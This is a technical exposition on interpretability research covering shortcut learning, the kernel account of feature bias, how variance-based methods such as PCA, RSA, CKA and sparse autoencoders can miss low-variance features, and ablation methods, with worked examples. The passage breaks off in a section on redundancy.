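The harder case is when one feature is easy to extract but another predicts the label better. To study it, Hermann and Lampinen replaced pictures with strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 numbers carried a *linear* feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 carried an *XOR* ("exclusive or") feature, which is 1 when exactly one of two particular inputs is 1.

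| First input | Second input | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither input alone predicts XOR. If the first is 1, for example, XOR is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. A weighted sum of the two doesn't work either. Suppose that weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $b$ gave a positive total exactly when XOR is 1. The two middle rows would require $w_2 + b > 0$ and $w_1 + b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The top and bottom rows would require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, which contradicts the first result. A network with a hidden layer can solve the problem by computing OR in one unit and AND in another, then subtracting the second from the first.

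Hermann and Lampinen chose a label for each of 256 training examples, then made each feature agree with the label at a set rate, called its predictivity. The XOR feature's predictivity was always 0.9, while the linear feature's varied from 0.5 to 1. They trained a simple five-layer network, a multilayer perceptron. To measure how much it relied on one feature, they tested it on examples in which the other no longer predicted the label.

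The network relied on XOR when the linear feature predicted the label poorly. As the linear feature became more predictive, the network switched to it before it had become the better predictor. At a predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied more on the linear feature than on XOR, although always following XOR would have been right 90% of the time and always following the linear feature only 80%. The features agree with the label independently of each other, so at these rates they disagree on 26% of examples, and XOR is right in 69% of those.

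The probes showed a similar imbalance. They could decode the linear feature from the last hidden layer fairly accurately even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode XOR reliably only when the network was using it. Probes with a hidden layer of their own, fitted to 2,048 examples, did little better. However, probes could recover a single input with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string that carried a useless feature. The layer therefore still held much of the information about individual inputs, but not their XOR when the task didn't need it.

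Training can also strengthen a feature and later suppress it. In runs where the linear feature had a predictivity of 0.65, it was decodable with about 75% accuracy before training, and the network learned it first. As the network then learned XOR, the linear feature became less decodable and the network used it less. This happens partly because the features compete to predict a single label, since Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) that a network can learn both an easy and a hard feature when it must report them separately.

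### More data and longer strings

A training set of 256 examples is very small, and the preference for the linear feature might disappear with more examples. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested a similar choice on much larger sets, using a generalisation of XOR called *k-parity*. A k-parity feature is 1 when an odd number of $k$ particular inputs are 1. These $k$ inputs made up about half of a string of $d$ inputs, and the network had to work out which ones they were. A longer string makes the feature less available, and reversing the answer in a fixed share of examples makes it less predictive.

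In one experiment, the first feature had 8 inputs and a predictivity of 0.85. The second had between 6 and 12 inputs and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a multilayer perceptron and a small transformer learned to use the better feature in every case. Some of the preference that Hermann and Lampinen observed may therefore come from training on too few examples.

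But more data did not always help. Paren also combined five weak features of predictivity 0.6 with one that predicted the label perfectly. With 8,000 examples, neither the multilayer perceptron nor the transformer learned to use the perfect feature when that feature had 10 or more inputs, unless the weak features had only two inputs each. When every training batch contained new examples, the multilayer perceptron improved, but the transformer often got worse.

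Across experiments with a single feature, the transformer coped better than the other network with low predictivity but worse with low availability. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two networks also differed in their learning rates and in how training restrained their weights.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

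Linear and XOR features are different kinds of feature, so comparing them cannot show how much more available a feature must be to outweigh a given loss of predictivity. Hermann and colleagues built a dataset in which they could adjust availability and predictivity separately. They were studying *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that works on its training data but fails elsewhere. For instance, networks trained on ImageNet classify largely by texture, so one could mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin.

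Each example has two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for the *core* feature and $z_s$ for the *shortcut*. The core feature predicts the label better, and the shortcut is more available. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, each number comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of $y\mu_i$. The sign of $z_i$ is the best guess at the label from that feature alone, and its predictivity is

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right),$$

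where erf is a standard function for areas under the bell curve. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network never receives $z_c$ and $z_s$ directly. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each by a random direction $w_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and by an *amplification* $\alpha_i$, then added the results:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how well it predicts the label. Another version makes a feature less available by *nesting* it, which means passing it through one or more layers of a random network. A classifier then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

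To measure what a trained network relied on, they gave it $n = 900$ test inputs spread evenly over the values of the two features. Let $\hat y_i$ be 1 if the network puts input $i$ in the positive class and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right),$$

which is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut may be correct, because it does carry information about the label. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and the correlation used in these experiments, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, rather than all of it. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.

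When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias towards the shortcut than shallow ones trained on the same data. Networks with linear units were close to unbiased, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

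Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours depended on the two features. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, favoured the circle when it was larger. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even though the square was the more reliable guide.

Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to tell water birds from land birds using Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99, so the background was almost unnecessary. Still, as the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell sharply on pictures whose background matched the other kind of bird. The best possible classifier would have been affected far less. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the background was grey, blurred,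 noisy or missing patches. These changes also mattered when they trained only the final classifier of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although the pretraining made it less dependent on the background.

### The kernel account of shortcuts

Training strengthens some features and suppresses others partly because a network learns different patterns at different speeds. The *neural tangent kernel* describes those speeds. It is a table that gives, for each pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In a very wide network, the table hardly changes during training, so it determines the whole course of learning.

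The table can be broken down into *eigenfunctions*. Each is a pattern of outputs over all inputs, such as high for pictures with water in the background and low for the rest. The network learns each pattern independently of the others, at a speed set by the pattern's *eigenvalue* $\lambda_i$. If training minimizes squared error, the part of the error that follows pattern $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ the learning rate, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast.

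Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to study networks with one hidden layer. They proved that amplifying a feature biases a network with *ReLU* units, which turn negative sums into zero, but not a linear network. In their analysis, the ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. It would therefore be more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with 0.9 once the shortcut was amplified more than about 1.24 times as much. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size, because the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity. The proof also approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples of each class lie close together.

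Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the last assumption and considered a different source of shortcuts, their presence in most of the training examples. In the usual version of Waterbirds, 95% of the water birds appear in front of water. Lim and colleagues modelled such data as clusters of different sizes and analysed a linear network. The patterns associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

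More surprisingly, the shortcut keeps its advantage after the network has finished learning. Suppose that the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. The network's final weight for cluster $k$ then has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in the cluster and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. When examples are widely scattered, the fit gives much less weight to a direction that few examples support. When they are tightly grouped, the size of the cluster hardly matters.

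Hermann and colleagues found linear networks unbiased, and Lim and colleagues found them prone to shortcuts, but the two results are compatible. Hermann and colleagues studied features that are larger in the input and counted only reliance beyond what the data justify, whereas Lim and colleagues measured the total influence of features that occur in more examples. The linear network in Lim and colleagues' study relies on the shortcut because the best linear fit to the lopsided data uses it.

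This result also weakens the common explanation that networks learn shortcuts because training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the *margin*, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, even after every answer is correct. Lim and colleagues showed that a strong penalty on large outputs, which removes the pressure for a wide margin, moves the boundary to where squared error would have put it, but the shortcut still influences the boundary.

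For real photographs, Lim and colleagues measured a feature's availability by how closely it matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortcut label had higher availability than the correct one. However, they chose each shortcut label by inspecting the network's predictions, so the test cannot show that high availability would have identified the shortcut in advance. They also note that the measure may miss a shortcut if the correct label depends on an even stronger one. In the theory, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can reduce its final weight, so the pattern a network learns fastest does not always have the most influence at the end.

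### Features unrelated to the label

Shortcuts help a network fit the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn features unrelated to the label. This seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training suppresses such features.

One theoretical model has core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. The two kinds lie in perpendicular directions, so a network could in principle learn one without the other. But as a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learned the core features, its weights for the background features also grew.

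Suppose a network has to separate triangles from squares, and every picture contains some grass, on average the same amount in both classes. One hidden unit happens to respond slightly more to triangles. Training on a triangle moves the unit's weights towards everything in that picture, including the grass. Training on a square moves them away from everything in that picture, but only if the unit is active, because the weights of an inactive ReLU unit receive no correction. The unit soon becomes inactive for squares, so squares no longer cancel the changes due to grass, and the unit's weight for grass increases. Zhang and colleagues proved that this does not happen in a linear network, where both classes always change the weights and the changes due to grass cancel.

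The background weights do no harm as long as pictures resemble the training set. If the amount of grass changes sharply, the unit may not activate even when a picture contains a triangle. In the theoretical model, the network makes almost no mistakes on data like the training set but many when the background shifts.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added a border of red pixels, uncorrelated with the labels, to photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. They trained a ResNet on these photographs and made images of what its learned features responded to. The colours in these images differed clearly from those for a network trained on the original photographs. This fits the theory, but the comparison is visual and doesn't estimate how much the red pixels affected the network's outputs.

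The conflict with suppression is smaller than it looks, because the two groups studied different quantities. Zhang and colleagues' theory concerns the size of the weights for background features, which start near zero. Hermann and Lampinen measured how well a probe could read a feature compared with an untrained network. A weight can grow while the feature becomes harder to read. Suppose that a unit's weights for shape and grass both start at 0.01, and training raises them to 1 and 0.2. The weight for grass has grown twentyfold, but if the two features vary equally, grass's share of the variation in the unit's weighted sum has fallen from 50% to about 4%. A small share alone doesn't make a feature unreadable, as shape in the two-unit layer showed, but it makes the feature harder to recover from a limited number of examples when many other features vary too.

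The two results also partly agree, since Hermann and Lampinen could still decode the irrelevant features of their pictures above chance. The theory of contamination doesn't cover every irrelevant feature, because it assumes that each background feature is present to some degree in every picture, with an average above zero. A feature that is equally often +1 and −1, like colour in the two-unit layer, has an average of zero, so the argument about grass does not apply to it. A more direct test would be to train networks on both kinds of feature, then probe those same networks and measure their weights.

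Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on a large and varied collection of pictures may *linearise* irrelevant features rather than remove them. These features would have their own directions in the representation, so a classifier trained later could ignore them. They offer preliminary evidence but no proof.

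## Why the strongest signal in a layer need not be the important one

Researchers often look for a layer's important features among those that account for most of its activity. Several standard methods favor these features because they score an analysis by how much of the variation in the activations it captures. Researchers can therefore miss a feature that accounts for little of this variation, even if the network depends on it.

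### Variance explained

The *variance explained* by a feature is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that one can predict from the feature's value. Let $\phi(I)$ be the activations for input $I$, minus their average over all inputs, and let $f(I)$ be the value of the feature. A linear regression finds the weights $W$ that best predict the activations from the feature. The variance explained, as Lampinen and colleagues measured it in 2024, is

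$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f(I) - \phi(I)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(I)\|^2}.$$

A probe predicts the feature from the activations, rather than the reverse, and it can give a very different picture of the same layer. Suppose one unit has the value $3c$ and another the value $s$, where $c$ and $s$ are each +1 or −1 and encode colour and shape. This is the earlier two-unit layer, rotated and scaled down so that each feature has its own unit, but the network now has to output both features. As before, colour explains 90% of the variance and shape 10%, and a linear readout recovers both without error.

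The size of a signal affects a probe's accuracy only relative to the noise. If each unit also carried random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best readout would get colour right 99.9% of the time and shape 84%.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) describes activations by a new set of perpendicular directions, in order of how much variance each explains. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, computes them from the covariance matrix

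$$\Sigma_X = \frac{1}{T}X^\top X,$$

where each of the $T$ rows of $X$ holds the centred activations for one input. The components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalues are their variances. In the example, the matrix has the variances of the two units, 9 and 1, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first component is exactly the colour direction. A researcher who kept only that component, to simplify the layer or to plot it, would lose shape completely.

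Regression has the same preference when researchers use it to predict all of one system's activations from another's, just as a reconstruction score does.

### Equal performance, unequal variance

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether training produces this kind of imbalance between features that a network needs equally. They trained a multilayer perceptron on strings of zeros and ones, with a separate output for each of two features. Each output was a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was the parity of four other inputs. This network, mentioned earlier, got both features right, although the easy one explained over 50% of the last hidden layer's variance and the hard one about 5%, according to their 2025 perspective.

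A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. With only those two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components. Examining single units did not reveal the hard feature clearly either, because most units that carried it varied even more with the easy one.

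To check that the network used both signals, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activations predicted for a feature's two values, then added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them. This reversed the network's answers about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other feature, except when the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the activations for its two values were closer together.

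The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Networks learn easy features first, for the reasons given in the kernel account, and features learned earlier tend to explain more variance. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order by training a network until it had mastered the hard feature, then adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and still explained more at the end of training.

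The rest of the gap has to do with the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. To compute XOR, the simplest parity feature, one network might subtract AND from OR, as described earlier. Another might add the outputs of two units, one active when only the first input is 1 and the other active when only the second is 1.

| First input | Second input | OR | AND | Only first | Only second | XOR |
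|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR and AND units have the same activations in the two middle rows, while the other pair has the same activations in the top and bottom rows. Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function, even a nonlinear one, can convert one pair's activations into the other's. By contrast, a linear transformation can convert any natural representation of a linear feature into any other. A network may also mix several ways of computing a hard feature, which spreads the variance over more directions and leaves less variance for the feature itself.

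To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs, which covers any intermediate step that uses only those inputs. The easy feature still explained much more variance if the network had learned both features together. If it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and sometimes the 16 patterns explained slightly more. However, the patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature in the untrained network, so some of the variance they explain may have nothing to do with computing parity.

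How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, some features were present in half of the examples and others, equally difficult, in only a tenth. The rarer features explained less variance, which Lampinen and colleagues attribute to slower learning. But part of the difference follows directly from how variance is calculated. A binary feature that equals 1 in a fraction $p$ of examples has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Even if both moved the activations by the same distance, the rare feature would contribute only 36% as much variance.

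In transformers that output several features in sequence, those earlier in the sequence explained more variance just before the output. Features with more possible values also explained more variance there. For example, which noun was the subject of a sentence explained more than whether that noun was singular or plural.

The easiest feature to learn doesn't always explain the most variance. When image networks were trained to identify colour, texture and shape, colour was the easiest to learn and explained the most variance in an ordinary convolutional network. In a ResNet, shape explained the most, even though the network learned it last. In multilayer perceptrons trained with dropout and Adam, a common optimization method, the harder feature sometimes explained slightly more variance by the end of training. Researchers therefore can't correct for a feature's difficulty by making the same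 adjustment in every network.

### Comparing one network with another

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems by asking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. For network $A$ and every pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes the distance between the two patterns of activation,

$$D^A_{ij} = d\big(\phi_A(I_i), \phi_A(I_j)\big),$$

and does the same for network $B$. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between their two lists of distances, with each pair counted once:

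$$\text{RSA}(A,B) = \text{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^A_{ij}, D^B_{ij}\big).$$

As *Representational geometry* explains, this avoids having to match units in one system to units in the other. But a feature that moves the activations further has more influence on the distances. This table uses straight-line distance to compare the layer with values $3c$ and $s$ to layers that carry only one of those features.

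| Pair of pictures | Both features | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, red square | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red triangle, blue triangle | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Red triangle, blue square | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Red square, blue triangle | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Blue triangle, blue square | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The layer with both features has a correlation of 0.998 with the colour layer and −0.44 with the shape layer. If colour and shape changed the activations by the same amount, both correlations would be 0.5.

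Hermann and Lampinen found this pattern in trained networks. A network trained to output both a linear and an XOR feature closely resembled one trained on the linear feature alone. They also compared networks trained on the artificial pictures, measuring the distance between two patterns of activation as one minus their correlation. Pairs of networks trained to classify shapes had an average similarity of 0.624, compared with 0.408 for pairs trained to classify textures and 0.619 for untrained pairs. Two networks that had learned the same texture task were therefore less alike, on average, than two untrained networks.

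The 2025 perspective reports that networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained only on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. The two ways of computing XOR show how this can happen. They give the same output for every input, but the RSA correlation between their hidden layers is −0.79. Similarly, when neuroscientists use the match between two people's brains as the upper limit on how well a model can match a brain, they may dismiss as noise something that both brains compute in incompatible ways.

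Low-variance features are also hard to detect in richer data. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested RSA on dimensions that describe objects. Broad dimensions such as "food-related" have high variance, while finer ones such as "fluffy/soft" have low variance. RSA became much worse at detecting dimensions as their variance fell. An alternative method, which isolates each dimension before testing it, still detected most of the dimensions.

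Ignoring variance altogether can make it harder to match layers across networks. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) nearly ignores it, because it looks for directions in two networks whose activations correlate as strongly as possible, however small those activations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a popular alternative, resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. CKA found consistent correspondences between the layers of networks trained from different random starts, while CCA did not. A likely reason is that most directions in a layer are noise. In the network that reports one easy and one hard feature, for instance, 62 of the last hidden layer's 64 dimensions cannot affect the output.

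Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) interpret such measures more favourably in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They show that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A high score therefore indicates shared information, although the average can hide disagreement about the one feature that a particular task needs. A high score also doesn't show that the networks work in the same way, and *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that nobody intended RSA or CKA to show this.

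### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it because a network may represent more features than it has units, in which case single units are hard to interpret. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

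$$L = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $z$ for how strongly each dictionary direction is active, $\hat a$ for the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ for the penalty on using many directions. The first term is a squared error, so omitting colour from the example layer would increase it nine times as much as omitting shape, even though the network needs both.

Braun and colleagues instead trained autoencoders to preserve the network's output. They inserted each autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activations into GPT-2 small, an early language model, and penalized changes in the model's predictions. These autoencoders harmed the predictions less than 45% as much as standard ones with the same number of active directions. The researchers also found a direction with little effect on the output that a standard autoencoder reconstructed faithfully but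 one of the new ones did not.

Reconstructions trained only to match the network's output may lead to the right predictions through different computations. They produced very different activations in later layers. Adding a penalty for those differences largely removed them and kept most of the benefit of matching the output.

In large language models, a single direction can distort the score that researchers use to judge an autoencoder. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. This component comes from *massive activations*, a few extremely large values at certain tokens, often the first. These values depend little on the text, but the model may still depend on them, because they let attention heads place their weight on those tokens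 when no other token is relevant. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token reduced the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

Let $w_1$ be the component's share of the variance. The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where "content" means everything outside the first component. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the content unexplained. Removing the component before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

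The fix did more for the stability of the results. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked the autoencoder's directions by how much harm removing each one did. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no counterpart in a separately trained autoencoder, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Several directions had jointly rebuilt the first component, and their unwanted parts cancelled out. Removing one direction left the others' unwanted parts uncancelled, which made it look important. In the models where the first component had dominated, at least 73% of the top 50 recurred once that component was handled separately.

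### Features that a network could hide completely

A simple probe can find a linear feature with low variance if researchers know what to look for. But Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system could compute with features in a form that no simple analysis would reveal. Their example is *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

On a clock numbered 0 to 9, adding the secret key 9 to 3 and the secret key 8 to 4 encrypts both numbers as 2. Anyone can add the encrypted numbers to get 4 without knowing what they stand for. Turning the clock back by both keys gives 7, the correct sum. If the keys are random, the encrypted numbers reveal nothing about the originals. Full schemes also allow multiplication, so they can carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

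The argument shows that a system can use features without representing them in a readable form, so a failed probe can't prove that a network ignores a feature. But this is only a possibility. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

The design of ordinary networks limits the argument further. A classifier's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, so any information in the output must be readable from that layer by a weighted sum. Only earlier layers could keep the information encrypted, and the network would have to learn to decrypt it by the last hidden layer. Normal training does not reward this extra computation. The possibility of encryption is therefore a good reason to interpret negative results carefully, but it gives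 little reason to expect that trained networks encrypt most of the information they use.

### Is it a bias?

"Bias" is arguably the wrong word here, because it isn't an error for a layer to give an easy feature more variance. Easy and hard features require different computations, and the difference in their variance affects what can be learned from the layer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a layer that contained both, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both predicted the label well.

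Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that the differences still bias the conclusions researchers draw. It seems best to use "bias" only for those conclusions. The two XOR networks take different intermediate steps, so their low similarity is accurate, but it would be wrong to infer that they compute different functions.

Lampinen and colleagues still see value in analysing representations. The easy features it finds do affect the output, and a network trained on both features resembles one trained only on the easy feature because both compute that feature. But the analysis may miss other features that the network computes. Interventions do not fully solve this problem, since researchers usually choose what to change by first running PCA, regression or clustering. A strong change to one feature may also override another mechanism that normally contributes to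 the same answer.

They mainly recommend starting with a thorough description of behaviour and looking for the features that each ability requires. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, this would quickly reveal what PCA had missed, because the first two components cannot account for any of the network's correct answers about parity.

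## Testing use by removal: ablating units, directions and layers

*Ablation* tests whether a network's output depends on part of its activity by removing or overwriting that part while the network runs, so that later layers receive the altered activations. Researchers run the network on the same inputs with and without the change and compare its accuracy. They do this to single units, to directions in a layer's activations, and to whole layers. At each scale, a drop in accuracy shows only that the network does worse after that particular change. The drop may come from the lost information or from the values that replaced the original activations. If accuracy doesn't drop, other parts of the network may carry the same information.

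### What replaces the missing activity

The next layer multiplies each unit's value by a weight, so an ablated unit must still have some value. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the unit's average over a set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the unit's value on another input chosen at random.

Setting a unit to zero can give a misleading result if the unit is never zero in normal use. Suppose that unit U is 10 for every picture, and that a unit in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(s + U - 10)$, where $s$ is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square. The later unit outputs 1 for triangles and 0 for squares. If researchers set U to zero, the later unit outputs 0 for every picture, and the network can no longer distinguish the shapes. U then looks essential, although it carries no information about shape. Mean ablation would replace U with its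 average, which is also 10, so the output would not change.

In a transformer, every block writes to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. In its experiments, a pruned model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

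Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the chosen inputs, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). If every input is an English sentence, a component's average output still carries the signal that the text is English. This helps researchers separate one task from general language processing, but the result depends on which inputs they choose.

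Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value does harm. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* adds false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects how important the part was. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace a part $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

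$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)\right].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal output for input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. A constant carries no information about the input, so if fixing $A$ at zero or its mean changes the output more than fixing it at $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing.

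Setting unit A to zero in the two-unit layer described earlier reduces the network's accuracy to 50%. Mean ablation has the same effect, because A's average is zero. But if A is fixed at 3, the network gets only the blue square wrong and scores 75%. No constant does better, so half of the original drop came from the choice of zero.

Li and Janson found a larger gap in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as using a resampled value.

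Resampling did worse than the mean here even though it uses only values that the component actually takes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) recommends copying activations from another input because this keeps them within their normal range. But a normal value can still conflict with the rest of the network's activity. Researchers often reduce this conflict by choosing a second input that differs from the first in only a few words.

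### Selective units and important units

Neuroscientists have long looked for cells that respond mainly to one kind of stimulus, and early interpretability researchers looked for similar units in networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

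$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Researchers set units to zero, one at a time, in three networks to test whether selective units matter more than others. In a multilayer perceptron for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the harm done by removing it. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than others.

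Morcos and colleagues ablated units by setting them to zero because setting them to their mean activation hurt performance more in their CIFAR-10 networks. Li and Janson found the reverse in GPT-2. A likely reason is that ReLU units often output exactly zero, so zero is a more typical value for them than their mean.

They also measured harm over all classes together, so removing a unit that was essential for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could affect only a tiny share of the pictures. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) discusses a later analysis by Zhou and colleagues that measured harm by the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. By this measure, selectivity was weakly related to harm, with a correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value. Some selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

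Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same variety in a digit network whose first hidden layer had only 20 units. Removing one unit reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another reduced it by 1.4. Removing a third reduced accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network failed to recognise the digit 1. This unit was the easiest to interpret but not the most important. Removing a fourth made the network 25.4 points worse overall but 5.7 points better at recognising the digit 5. The best guide to a unit's importance was how much its incoming weights had changed during training.

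In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three small convolutional networks to recognise digits, Japanese characters and clothes. They drew maps that placed units with similar activity close together. For a given class, the most active units, the most selective units and the units whose removal did the most harm formed different clusters. They concluded that none of these measures alone is enough to identify an important unit. The comparison was mainly visual, but it gives reason to doubt ablation too, since removing one unit at a time can't reveal a group that works together.

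### Redundancy

Suppose two units in a network, $a$ and $b$, both equal +1 for triangles and −1 for squares, and the network answers "triangle" when $a + b$ is positive.

| Units set to zero | Sum for a triangle | Sum for a square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| $a$ | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| $b$ | 1 | −1 | 100% |
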